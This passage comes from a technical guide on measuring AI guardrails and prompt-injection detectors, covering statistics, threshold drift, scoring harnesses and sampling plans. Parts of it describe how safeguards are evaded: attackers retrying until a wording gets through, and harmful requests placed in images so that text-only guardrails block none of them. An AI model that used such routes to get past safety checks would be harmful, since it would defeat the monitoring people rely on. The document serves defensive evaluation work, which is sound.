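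### Logging verdicts without blocking

Anthropic measured the 0.05% in a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow run, a guardrail logs its verdict on each live message but doesn't act on it. This lets the operator test the guardrail on real messages without a bad threshold harming users.

Blocking changes which messages users send. Suppose 10,000 users each send one legitimate message and the guardrail flags 100 of them. In a shadow run, its block rate is 1%. If it blocks those messages, and each affected user tries two more wordings that it also blocks, it records 300 blocks in 10,200 messages, or 2.9%. If the affected users leave instead, the block rate may fall the next day because the users it wrongly blocked are no longer sending messages.

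Block counts can also depend on what the service offers after a block. Fable 5 can switch automatically to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a message. Users who turn this off can edit the message and try again, so the same classifier could record more blocks with automatic switching off.

Attackers also react to blocks, so recall measured in a shadow run may be too high. A blocked attacker may try different approaches until one succeeds, but a shadow run misses those later attempts because the attacker already got an answer. If an older guardrail is already blocking messages, the shadow run also records traffic from attackers who have adapted to that guardrail.

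The refusal rates for Anthropic's four systems are harder to compare because they may have been measured under different conditions. According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, the rates come from the first week after deployment, but according to the main text, the production system's rate comes from the month-long shadow run. If the other three systems were blocking messages when they were measured, users' reactions could account for some of the difference.

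After a shadow run, Uber uses limited enforcement before it fully activates a new version. An operator could measure users' reactions at this stage by randomly choosing which users the guardrail can block, then comparing how often the two groups retry or leave. Randomizing by message wouldn't work as well, because a blocked message can affect the user's next one.

### No blocks in 1,732 requests

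A test may also find no false positives. In *BACGUARD*, Ndebugre (2026) tested a system that stops web users from reaching other people's data, and it blocked none of 1,732 benign requests. The system guards web applications rather than chatbots, but the statistics are the same.

If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no errors in n independent requests is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

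f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 1,732 benign requests produces no false positives, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 0.17%. Ndebugre gives a limit of 0.22%, which matches the slightly more cautious Wilson interval. A rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 wrongly blocked requests per million, so a test with no false positives doesn't show that they are negligible in use. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would require about 6,000 benign requests and no errors.

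The requests also came from a traffic generator that simulated users with different roles, so the limit applies only to similar requests. A separate test with an automated browser reached parts of the applications that the synthetic requests had missed. Ndebugre acknowledges that a fuller evaluation needs real production traffic.

Repeated requests weaken the result further. BACGUARD decides most cases by fixed rules, so it normally gives identical requests the same verdict. If the 1,732 requests were repeats of only 100 distinct ones, the limit would be about 3%.

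The same caution applies to attacks. On one application, BACGUARD stopped all 150 attacks, but these were five scenarios repeated 30 times each. The lower bound on recall would be about 98% if all 150 attacks were independent, but it is only about 55% if each scenario counts once. Ndebugre notes that the published intervals measure consistency between repeats, not performance on new cases.

### When the model changes and the threshold stays

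A threshold that worked on last month's logs can fail after a model update. Shire and Kim, who created PIDS-Bench, showed this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), using probes like the one in Anthropic's production system. They trained each probe on an open model's activations and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version and left the probe and threshold unchanged.

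They made 18 such comparisons across 16 model updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. Eight of those ten comparisons were in a group of nine where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. The other nine mostly involved models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a typical operator would face. In that group, two rates at least doubled and one fell by more than half. The two groups also used different input formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

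The table shows the largest rise and the one large fall, both in versions of Mistral 7B.

| Update | FPR | Recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Chat model v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% to 0.06% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

ROC-AUC barely moved because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which flags 1% of benign scores. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is now 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 15%. Attack scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Real updates can also change the spread of the scores. A model using only the mean and spread predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5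 in 90.5% of 63 cases.

An operator watching the block rate would notice the first update, because blocks would rise about fifteenfold. The second update would look like an improvement, because users would complain less and, if attacks were rare, blocks would fall by more than 90%. But the probe would miss nearly two-thirds of attacks, up from about a quarter.

The fix is to run stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. In the first group of nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old recall, though. After the first update in the table, recall with the new threshold was 35.1%, so the earlier jump to 79.1% had come from flagging more prompts, both harmful and benign.

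An operator therefore has to keep the prompts themselves, because scores from the old model can't be converted reliably. The prompts also need to be free of attacks. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the new threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% limit on 1,000 prompts allows ten flags, and the ten attacks accounted for all of them, which pushed the threshold above every benign prompt. Under a stricter limit, fewer attacks are enough to do this. Anthropic calibrated several of its classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and at that rate one high-scoring attack per thousand messages would have the same effect.

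A separate guardrail that reads only the user's message isn't affected in this way, because its scores don't depend on the protected model. Its threshold can still go out of date if the traffic changes, for example when a service gains users in a new country or profession. Old prompts can't correct for that, so the operator also needs a recent sample of labelled messages.

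## HiveTraceGuard-Pro and Gate AI: comparing guardrails scored in different ways

Two teams can test the same guardrail on the same public dataset and publish very different scores because they use different formulas or scoring code. When the datasets differ too, the labels may follow different definitions of harm.

### Three scores called F1

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a small guardrail for Russian and English made by their company, HiveTraceLab. They report three quantities with F1 in the name:

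- Harm-F1 is the usual F1, with harmful messages as the positive class.
- Macro-F1 is the average of harm-F1 and the F1 for safe messages, which is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).
- Combined-F1 has the same formula as harm-F1, but a different program calculates it after pooling sets of safe and harmful messages.

Harm-F1 and macro-F1 can move in opposite directions. The table shows the guardrail's results on two sets of model replies. The scores are calculated the same way as for incoming messages. The developers used the first set to choose between versions of the guardrail, and ran the final version once on the second.

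| | Development set | Reserved set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 61 of 945 | 85 of 156 |
| Recall | 82.0% | 77.6% |
| False-positive rate | 4.3% | 56.3% |
| Harm-F1 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| Harm-F1 from flagging everything | 0.121 | 0.705 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.821 | 0.602 |

The guardrail was worse at both catching harmful replies and passing safe ones on the reserved set, yet its harm-F1 was slightly higher there because harmful replies make up 54% of that set and only 6.5% of the other. Flagging every reply in the reserved set would have produced a higher harm-F1 than the guardrail did. Macro-F1 fell, as it should have, because it also measures how well the guardrail handles safe replies.

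*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, gives a similar example. On R-Judge, a set of records of AI agents' behaviour, answering "unsafe" every time gets a harm-F1 of 0.690, higher than five real models scored. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 97% of the safe records, but its harm-F1 was only 0.702. Those figures imply that it caught about 56% of the unsafe records, which would give it a macro-F1 of about 0.74, compared with 0.345 for always answering "unsafe".

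Macro-F1 can also mislead when attacks are rare. On HiveTraceLab's development set, a guardrail that let everything through, including every harmful reply, would still have a macro-F1 of 0.48.

Adding more safe messages to a test set can lower F1 even when the false-positive rate improves. On 345 harmful prompts and 450 safe ones, HiveTraceLab's guardrail had a false-positive rate of 5.3% and a harm-F1 of 0.946. With the same harmful prompts and 4,234 safe ones, the false-positive rate fell to 1.6%, but harm-F1 fell to 0.889 because the number of false positives rose from 24 to 69.

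"Macro-F1" can also mean the average of a detector's F1 scores across datasets, which is how *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) uses it. The paper's own detector, Gate, scores 0.974 on all the messages pooled together and 0.957 when averaged by dataset. The average is lower because small datasets on which Gate does badly count as much as large ones.

### One model, two scoring harnesses

Oblakov and colleagues scored their guardrail with two harnesses, programs that format the inputs, run the model and compute the metrics. They used one to compare guardrails and the other for internal tests. The two gave noticeably different results on the 945 replies in the development set.

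Readers can calculate the counts from the published rates. In the comparison harness, for example, the guardrail missed 16.4% of 61 harmful replies, or 10, and flagged 2.6% of 884 safe replies, or 23.

| | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 51 | 50 |
| False negatives | 10 | 11 |
| False positives | 23 | 38 |
| True negatives | 861 | 846 |
| Precision | 0.689 | 0.568 |
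| Harm-F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |

The totals differ by only fifteen false positives and one miss, but precision drops by 12 points because there are so few true positives. If half the replies had been harmful and the error rates had stayed the same, F1 would have been about 0.90 in one harness and 0.88 in the other.

Harnesses can also disagree on individual messages while producing similar overall scores. On a set of disguised requests, the two harnesses gave F1 scores of 0.853 and 0.852, but the internal one recorded 25 more false positives and 15 fewer misses. More verdicts may have changed than these differences show, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Oblakov and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but they note that the harnesses run the same weights through different software, which can produce different labels for identical messages.

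Results from different organisations can be much further apart. The table compares F1 scores on ToxicChat from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, *YuFeng-XGuard* (a 2026 report on another Alibaba guardrail) and HiveTraceLab. Qwen3Guard has two scores in the first two columns because it has a strict and a loose setting.

| Guardrail | Qwen team | XGuard team | HiveTraceLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.538 | 0.484 | 0.299 |
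| WildGuard, 7B | 0.708 | 0.641 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 0.651 / 0.777 | 0.589 / 0.765 | 0.549 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | not tested | 0.744 | 0.530 |

WildGuard's score varies by 27 points. All four guardrails did worst in HiveTraceLab's harness, probably because of something that affects every model, such as the dataset version or the choice of labels, rather than a mistake in running one of them. The gap is even larger on SafeRLHF, a collection of model answers, where Llama Guard 3 scores 0.452 in the Qwen team's report and 0.889 in the XGuard team's.

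Sometimes a team can find out why its score differs from the published one. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce one guardrail's published F1 of 0.775 on WildGuard's test set. The attempt gave 0.645, and some of the guardrail's answers lacked the field that should have contained the verdict on the model's reply.

### What a vendor's comparison table can show

HiveTraceLab compared HiveTraceGuard-Pro with 34 other guardrails, including three of its own earlier models. It ran them all itself, which is better than reusing published scores. HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third on combined scores across 19 groups of datasets, but the company had written three of those groups and used them during development. HiveTraceGuard-Pro came fifth on the 16 public groups alone.

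The ranking also depends on how HiveTraceLab combines the scores. It uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the 19 scores and takes the 19th root, so one score near zero sharply lowers the overall score. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gets 0.0006 overall, but this is a poor measure of how well it detects injections, because most of the groups test for other kinds of harm.

Goehausen and Sousa tested Gate on 12,111 messages from 16 public datasets and compared its results with scores that others had published for its rivals, which they didn't rerun. They used one threshold for every dataset, with an overall false-positive rate of about 1%. This is closer to real use than choosing the best threshold for each dataset. They also avoided choosing the threshold by pooled F1, which would have been misleading. About 73% of the messages are attacks, so a threshold that quadrupled the false-positive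 rate to 4.2% would have raised pooled F1 from 0.974 to 0.987.

The main metric changes with the dataset. Goehausen and Sousa use recall for datasets that contain only attacks, the share of messages correctly passed for those that contain only legitimate ones, and F1 for balanced sets. Five of the comparisons show the range:

| Dataset | Main metric | Gate | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Recall | 99.4% | 97.2%* |
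| WildGuard, benign only | Share passed | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| deepset | F1 | 90.8% | 88.0%* |
| BIPIA | F1 | 80.2% | 88.0%* |
| ILION-Bench | F1 | 74.6% | 85.2%* |

These choices suit the individual datasets, but they make the overall tally hard to interpret. Gate came first on eight of the 15 datasets with published rivals. A detector that flagged everything would come first on every dataset scored by recall, and one that flagged nothing would come first on those with only legitimate messages. The best rival also changes from row to row, so the table doesn't show which product is Gate's closest competitor overall.

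Gate leads on those eight datasets by 0.4 to 10.8 points, but WildGuard's ToxicChat scores from different organisations vary by more than that. Goehausen and Sousa give confidence intervals for Gate's scores, but these account for the choice of messages, not for differences in how organisations ran their tests.

The asterisks mark scores that a rival's own developers reported. Goehausen and Sousa treat these as upper bounds because the rival may have trained on the same data. Seven of the 15 best rival scores have an asterisk. If such a score is an upper bound, a win for Gate is convincing, though a loss may not be. But a developer's score could also be too low for a fair comparison, for instance if the developer used a stricter harness.

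Gate's scores are also self-reported, though they have no asterisk. Goehausen and Sousa used cross-validation, which splits the messages into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Gate had therefore trained on other messages from every dataset in the table, an advantage some rivals may not have had. The version customers use was also trained on internal data, so its results could differ from the published ones.

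### Matching false-positive rates

A detector that blocks more legitimate messages will usually catch more attacks, so comparing F1 scores at different false-positive rates can be misleading. Where a rival's false-positive rate on a dataset is available, Goehausen and Sousa therefore adjust Gate's threshold to match it and compare the scores again.

Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate can reverse a result. On ILION-Bench, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had an F1 of 80.9% with a false-positive rate of 29.5%. Gate's F1 was 74.6% at its usual threshold, but 83.9% when it was also allowed to flag 29.5% of the legitimate messages. The original gap therefore came at least partly from the difference in thresholds.

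Matching doesn't make the rest of the test equal. The rival's score still comes from another harness, and possibly from a different version or sample of the dataset. Matching also requires a separate threshold for each dataset, which the main comparison avoids. Against Lakera, Gate's threshold is set to allow 0.7% false positives on one dataset and 29.5% on another, and an operator with mixed traffic couldn't use both settings at once.

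Goehausen and Sousa also choose each matched threshold on the same messages they then score, which they acknowledge slightly inflates Gate's results. The inflation may be larger on small datasets. BIPIA has only 125 messages here, and choosing a threshold specifically for it raised Gate's F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%, so that Gate won a comparison it had otherwise lost.

The selection of matched results also favours Gate. In the comparison with the best rival, the table includes a matched result only if moving the threshold improves Gate's score. On three other datasets, Lakera's false-positive rate wasn't available, so the researchers assumed 1%. Gate leads by 30 points in one of these comparisons, but nobody knows whether the two detectors blocked similar numbers of legitimate messages.

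Running both detectors through the same harness, with thresholds chosen on separate data, would solve most of these problems. The evaluator would still have to choose a false-positive rate that matters to the operator, since a comparison at 29.5% is of little use to one who can tolerate only 1%.

### Different definitions of harm

A guardrail can follow its own policy perfectly and still score poorly if the test labels follow a different policy. *CourtGuard* gives the example of HarmBench, whose labels depend on whether an attack succeeded in getting prohibited content. The same answer can get a different label under a policy that forbids any practical help with a harmful act.

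Such conflicts seem to be common. When the XGuard team relabelled training data from many sources under one policy, some labels flipped between safe and unsafe, and the team removed conflicting examples, about 10% of the data. Language models did the relabelling, so some of the flips may be mistakes. If a tenth of the labels in a balanced test set followed a different policy, with the differing labels split equally between safe and unsafe, a guardrail that applied its own policy perfectly would have an F1 of 0.90.

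Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for messages that one policy might allow and another forbid. Its developers trained some models to flag more messages and others to flag fewer, then gave this label to training examples on which the models disagreed. Most test sets have only two labels, so an evaluator has to count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
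|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| HarmBench | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.889 | 0.856 |
| Average | 0.862 | 0.863 |

These are F1 scores for the 8B model on English prompts. The averages for the two modes are almost identical, but the scores on three of the sets differ by 12 to 15 points between modes. The XGuard paper reports the same pattern from its own run of the model, which scored 0.637 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 0.813 in loose mode.

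The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard a headline average of 0.900 and states that this uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set. Either mode alone averages about 0.86, slightly below the 0.870 of a rival, PolyGuard. An operator can reasonably choose a mode to suit a known policy, but has to do so before seeing the test results.

The mode can also change how far ahead a competitor appears to be. HaloGuard's developers list scores for Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI set and ToxicChat that match its strict-mode scores. Against Qwen3Guard's loose-mode scores, HaloGuard's lead shrinks from 19 points to 6 on the OpenAI set and from 16 to 2 on ToxicChat.

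In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of policy more directly by changing the labels on the same messages. Annotators corrected a language model's draft labels to sort 2,000 prompts into five severity levels, from benign to extreme. A strict policy counted everything above benign as unsafe, while a loose one counted only the top two levels. Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one, even after the researchers chose a new threshold for each.

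Part of that drop probably comes from the smaller share of unsafe prompts under the loose policy. Half the prompts are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels, so 50% are unsafe under the strict policy but only 25% under the loose one. A guardrail with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% under both policies would see its F1 fall from 0.90 to 0.82. GPT-5's scores varied by a similar amount, just over 8%. Ding and colleagues could separate this effect from other causes of the drop by giving each policy's test set the same share of unsafe prompts.

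### Did the guardrail refuse, or the model?

Some evaluations test a guardrail together with the model behind it and count how many harmful requests are refused. That count includes requests that the guardrail let through but the model refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's in *0%, 45%, or 99%*.

The researchers put WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models that accept text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. When WildGuard blocked a request, the system returned a fixed message without sending the request to the model. They counted exact copies of that message as guardrail blocks and used a language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

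| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last condition can't occur in a live service, because an attacker wouldn't send the plain request alongside the disguised one. It can occur in a test if the code passes the wrong text to the guardrail. Zhang and colleagues found that one widely used benchmark stores both texts side by side without marking which is which. They didn't find any published results inflated by this.

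A total refusal rate can hide a guardrail that does nothing, because it also counts requests the model itself refuses. In a further test, one of the models received 100 requests in images. With a guardrail that reads images, the total was 100: the guardrail blocked 99 and the model refused the other one. With a text-only guardrail, the total was still 91, but the guardrail blocked none and the model refused all 91. Two text-only guardrails also passed all 200 legitimate requests in images, but their false-positive rate of zero isn't evidence of accuracy, because they couldn't read the requests.

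The guardrail's share of refusals still doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Without WildGuard, between 39% and 60% of the disguised requests got harmful answers. WildGuard lowered that rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, although it blocked 28% to 30% of requests. When the test gave WildGuard the plain requests, the reduction was 38 to 59 points. These figures come from two models and two kinds of disguise, so the size of the effect could be quite different with others.

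An evaluator can use saved answers to distinguish the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals, because the guardrail's message is known. To measure how much protection the guardrail adds, the evaluator must rerun the same requests with the guardrail switched off.

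## A worked plan for a mixed test set

A hypothetical shop runs a customer-service assistant behind an input guardrail and has a log of one million messages from the past month. The guardrail flagged 5,000 of them. The shop wants to know how many attacks the guardrail stops, how many customers it wrongly blocks and whether a competing guardrail would do better.

The shop first has to write down what counts as an attack. In *BELLS-O*, a harmless request inside a jailbreak prompt counts as benign, whereas Capital One labelled any request to adopt a persona as an attack. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks in *BELLS-O* and flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. Under Capital One's rule, many of those false positives might count as true positives.

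### Five parts, five questions

The shop builds its test set from five parts. It removes personal details from the log messages, and two people label each one.

| Part | Messages | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged log messages | 5,000 | 1 missed attack | How many attacks get through in live use? |
| Random sample of flagged log messages | 500 | 100 attacks, 400 legitimate | How often is a flag correct? |
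| Hard benign log messages | 1,000 | 150 flagged | Which customers does the guardrail block most? |
| Public attacks | 1,000 | 900 caught | Does it catch well-known attacks? |
| Synthetic attacks in the style of the logs | 1,000 | 600 caught | Does it catch attacks that look like customer messages? |

The shop picks the hard benign messages by topic and form, without looking at the guardrail's verdicts. They might include a customer who pastes in a phishing email to ask if it's real, or one who writes "ignore my last message". Some hard cases look ordinary to a person. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) tested a pattern-matching guardrail that checks draft replies for personal data and forbidden promises. It wrongly flagged a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number as card numbers.

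For the synthetic attacks, the shop lists 100 scenarios, such as getting another customer's address or a refund for an order that never existed. A language model writes ten versions of each, imitating the length, spelling and tone of real customer messages. The same model also rewrites 1,000 harmless log messages as a control, which is kept outside the five parts. If the guardrail flags the rewrites much more often than ordinary messages, it is probably reacting to the model's style.

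The model that writes the attacks shouldn't be related to any guardrail in the test. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. After a different model paraphrased the 380 synthetic requests, the small Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. Only about a third of the 1,100 harmful requests were synthetic, so its detection rate on those probably fell by around 9 percentage points.

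Pooling all five parts gives 1,600 true positives, 550 false positives and 501 misses, for an F1 of 0.75. We can't answer any of the five questions from this score, and adding another 1,000 public attacks, with the same recall as the existing ones, would raise it to 0.81.

One source can dominate a pooled score. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested injection detectors at eBay on 47,611 messages. Attacks made up 88% of the messages, and 86% of those attacks came from BIPIA. A detector that flagged every message would score an F1 of 0.94 on this mixture. Lan and colleagues don't use F1, and they warn that their pooled results describe only this mixture.

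### Weighting the log samples

The two random log samples together represent the whole month, but the shop labelled one in ten flagged messages and only one in 199 unflagged ones. Each labelled flagged message therefore has to count as 10 messages in the log, and each labelled unflagged message as 199.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the log | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Messages labelled | 500 | 5,000 |
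| Weight of each label | 10 | 199 |
| Attacks found | 100 | 1 |
| Estimated attacks in the log | 1,000 | 199 |
| Estimated legitimate messages in the log | 4,000 | 994,801 |

The shop can now estimate the metrics for live traffic:

Recall = 1,000 / (1,000 + 199) = 0.83

FPR = 4,000 / (4,000 + 994,801) = 0.40%

Precision is 0.20, F1 is 0.32 and attacks make up 0.12% of messages.

The same method works with any number of samples, as long as every message in the log had a known chance of selection above zero. If message i had a chance πᵢ of selection, its weight is wᵢ = 1 / πᵢ, and

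Recall = (sum of wᵢ over flagged attacks) / (sum of wᵢ over all attacks)

FPR = (sum of wᵢ over flagged legitimate messages) / (sum of wᵢ over all legitimate messages)

This is inverse-probability weighting. The shop leaves hard benign messages, public attacks and synthetic attacks out of these sums because it didn't draw them at random from the log.

Without the weights, the same 5,500 labels would give a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 7.4%. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest. The system there sends suspicious posts to human reviewers and passes the rest, so reviewers see nearly every post it flags but only the occasional audited post that it passes. The team records each post's chance of being audited and uses it to weight their estimate of the miss rate.

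Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights, which makes estimates more stable but can bias them. If the shop capped its weights at 50, its one missed attack would count as 50 instead of 199, and recall would appear to be 95%.

#### One missed attack

The estimate of 199 misses depends on a single message. If the shop had drawn a different 5,000 messages, it could easily have found no missed attacks, or three. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for one attack in 5,000 runs from about 0.0005% to 0.11%, or between 5 and 1,108 misses in the log. With 1,000 attacks caught, recall could be from about 0.47 to 0.99.

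The number of attacks caught is also an estimate, so the full uncertainty is slightly larger. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) suggests a bootstrap when both numbers are estimates. A bootstrap repeatedly redraws the sample from itself and recalculates the metric. It works poorly with only one miss, because 37% of the redrawn samples contain none. The interval would be roughly 0.63 to 1.00, and its lower end is too optimistic.

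The false-positive rate is much more certain. The 400 legitimate messages among 500 flags give an interval of about 0.38% to 0.42%.

Labelling more random messages would improve the recall estimate very slowly. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows that the number of labels needed to estimate recall to a given precision is inversely proportional to the prevalence of attacks. Measuring a recall of 0.83 to within 5 percentage points takes about 213 attacks. At the shop's prevalence, finding that many would take a random sample of about 177,000 messages.

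Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. The shop ranks its unflagged messages by a second classifier's score, divides them into bands and samples some bands more heavily. In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, the best version of this method needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend labelling a few messages from each band first, to see where more labels would help most. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. Marsigli (2026) proves in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* that, under mild conditions, combining bands with unequal selection chances within them gives a smaller error than either method alone.

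Even so, stratified sampling may not rule out a low recall. Suppose the shop labels 2,500 of the 20,000 most suspicious unflagged messages and finds 20 attacks, which implies an estimated 160 misses among the 20,000. It labels another 2,500 from the remaining 975,000 and finds none. The estimated recall is 0.86, and the shop has 20 missed attacks to study instead of one. But the 975,000 messages could contain about 1,170 attacks, in which case recall would be 0.43.

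#### Labelling mistakes

When attacks are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the results. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the posts labelled as violations don't break the rule.

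The effect on the shop's recall would be just as large. If its labellers mistook one in 1,000 legitimate messages for an attack, they would add about five false misses to the unflagged sample. The estimated number of misses would rise from 199 to 1,194, and recall would fall from 0.83 to 0.46. A third person should therefore check every supposed miss. The shop also needs to recheck some of the messages labelled legitimate, because labellers may also overlook attacks subtle enough to get past the guardrail.

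The log can't provide enough missed attacks to show what the guardrail is bad at. The public and synthetic attacks provide 500. They show that the guardrail is much worse at catching attacks written like customer messages, but they don't measure recall on live traffic.

### How many messages to label

By the same zero-error formula as for BACGUARD, the shop needs about 3,000 legitimate messages with no false positives to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. A guardrail with a true rate of 0.05% would meet that target but have only a 22% chance of passing the test, so a larger sample that allows a few false positives is fairer.

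Telling two guardrails apart takes more messages. If each guardrail runs on its own random sample, the number needed per guardrail is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two false-positive rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For rates of 0.5% and 1.0%,

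n = 7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

With 1,000 messages per guardrail, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

### Comparing guardrails on the same messages

Running both guardrails on the same messages usually takes fewer labels, because messages on which they agree don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. Let b be the number of legitimate messages that only guardrail A flags, and c the number that only B flags. If the two have the same false-positive rate, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

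(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose A flags 47 of 4,700 legitimate messages and B flags 23, including 20 that A also flags. Then b is 27, c is 3 and the statistic is 19.2, which is strong evidence that B has the lower false positive rate. If they shared no false positives, b would be 47, c would be 23 and the statistic would be 8.2.

The saving depends on this overlap. If B's false-positive rate is 0.5%, A's is 1.0%, and A also flags four-fifths of B's false positives, about 2,200 shared messages give 80% power. With fewer than 25 disagreements, it's better to use the exact version of the test, as Chandrahas (2026) does in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models.

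The shop should run the significance test separately on attacks and legitimate messages. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found no significant difference between PromptGuard and a guardrail called Mamba on one mixed dataset (p = 0.076). Yet PromptGuard flagged all 100 benign messages, while Mamba passed 58 of them, so all 58 disagreements on benign messages favour Mamba. PromptGuard's advantage on attacks must have offset most of that in the combined test.

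Comparing many guardrails increases the chance of a false discovery. Five guardrails make ten pairs to compare, so the shop needs a correction such as Holm's method, which sets a stricter standard for significance as comparisons are added. Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant.

#### Related messages

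McNemar's test and the usual confidence intervals assume that messages are independent, but copies of one customer message aren't, and neither are ten wordings of one synthetic attack.

The loss of information can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, studied DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was about three times larger after accounting for questions that shared a passage, so the test gave roughly as much information as 1,000 independent questions. *BELLS-O* includes a set of 9,069 jailbreak prompts made from only 11 base requests, which tests a guardrail on many forms of disguise but few subjects.

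Resampling whole groups solves this problem. For log messages, the program draws conversations at random with replacement, keeps every labelled message in each chosen conversation and recalculates the metric. For constructed attacks, it draws whole seed families. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Comparisons between two guardrails should use the same method and keep both verdicts on each message together.

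Suppose the 1,000 public attacks come from 50 families of 20, and the correlation between verdicts within a family is 0.5. The variance of the recall estimate is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times what it would be for independent attacks. The confidence interval around a recall of 90% grows from about ±2 percentage points to about ±6. Adding new families would narrow it much more than adding new wordings to the old ones.

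### Choosing the threshold

The shop chooses its threshold on the previous month's messages and a separate set of attack families, then leaves it unchanged for the test. In their experiments with updated models, Gao and colleagues likewise set the threshold on one month of data and test it on the next. This split also shows whether the threshold still works after a month of changes in traffic.

The choice depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed attack costs C_miss and a wrongly blocked message costs C_block, the expected cost per message at threshold t is

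Cost(t) = p × (1 − R(t)) × C_miss + (1 − p) × f(t) × C_block

Here p is the share of attacks in live traffic, and R(t) and f(t) are the recall and false-positive rate at that threshold. Suppose the shop considers three thresholds and expects these errors per million messages:

| Threshold | Missed attacks | Legitimate messages blocked | Cost if a miss equals 10 blocks | Cost if a miss equals 50 blocks | Cost if a miss equals 200 blocks |
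|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Middle | 199 | 4,000 | 5,990 | 13,950 | 43,800 |
| High | 400 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 | 81,000 |

The middle threshold results in the least total harm if one missed attack does as much harm as 15 to 111 wrongly blocked messages, so the shop needs only a rough estimate of this ratio. It chooses 50, because a successful attack might expose a customer's address, while a blocked customer can usually phone instead.

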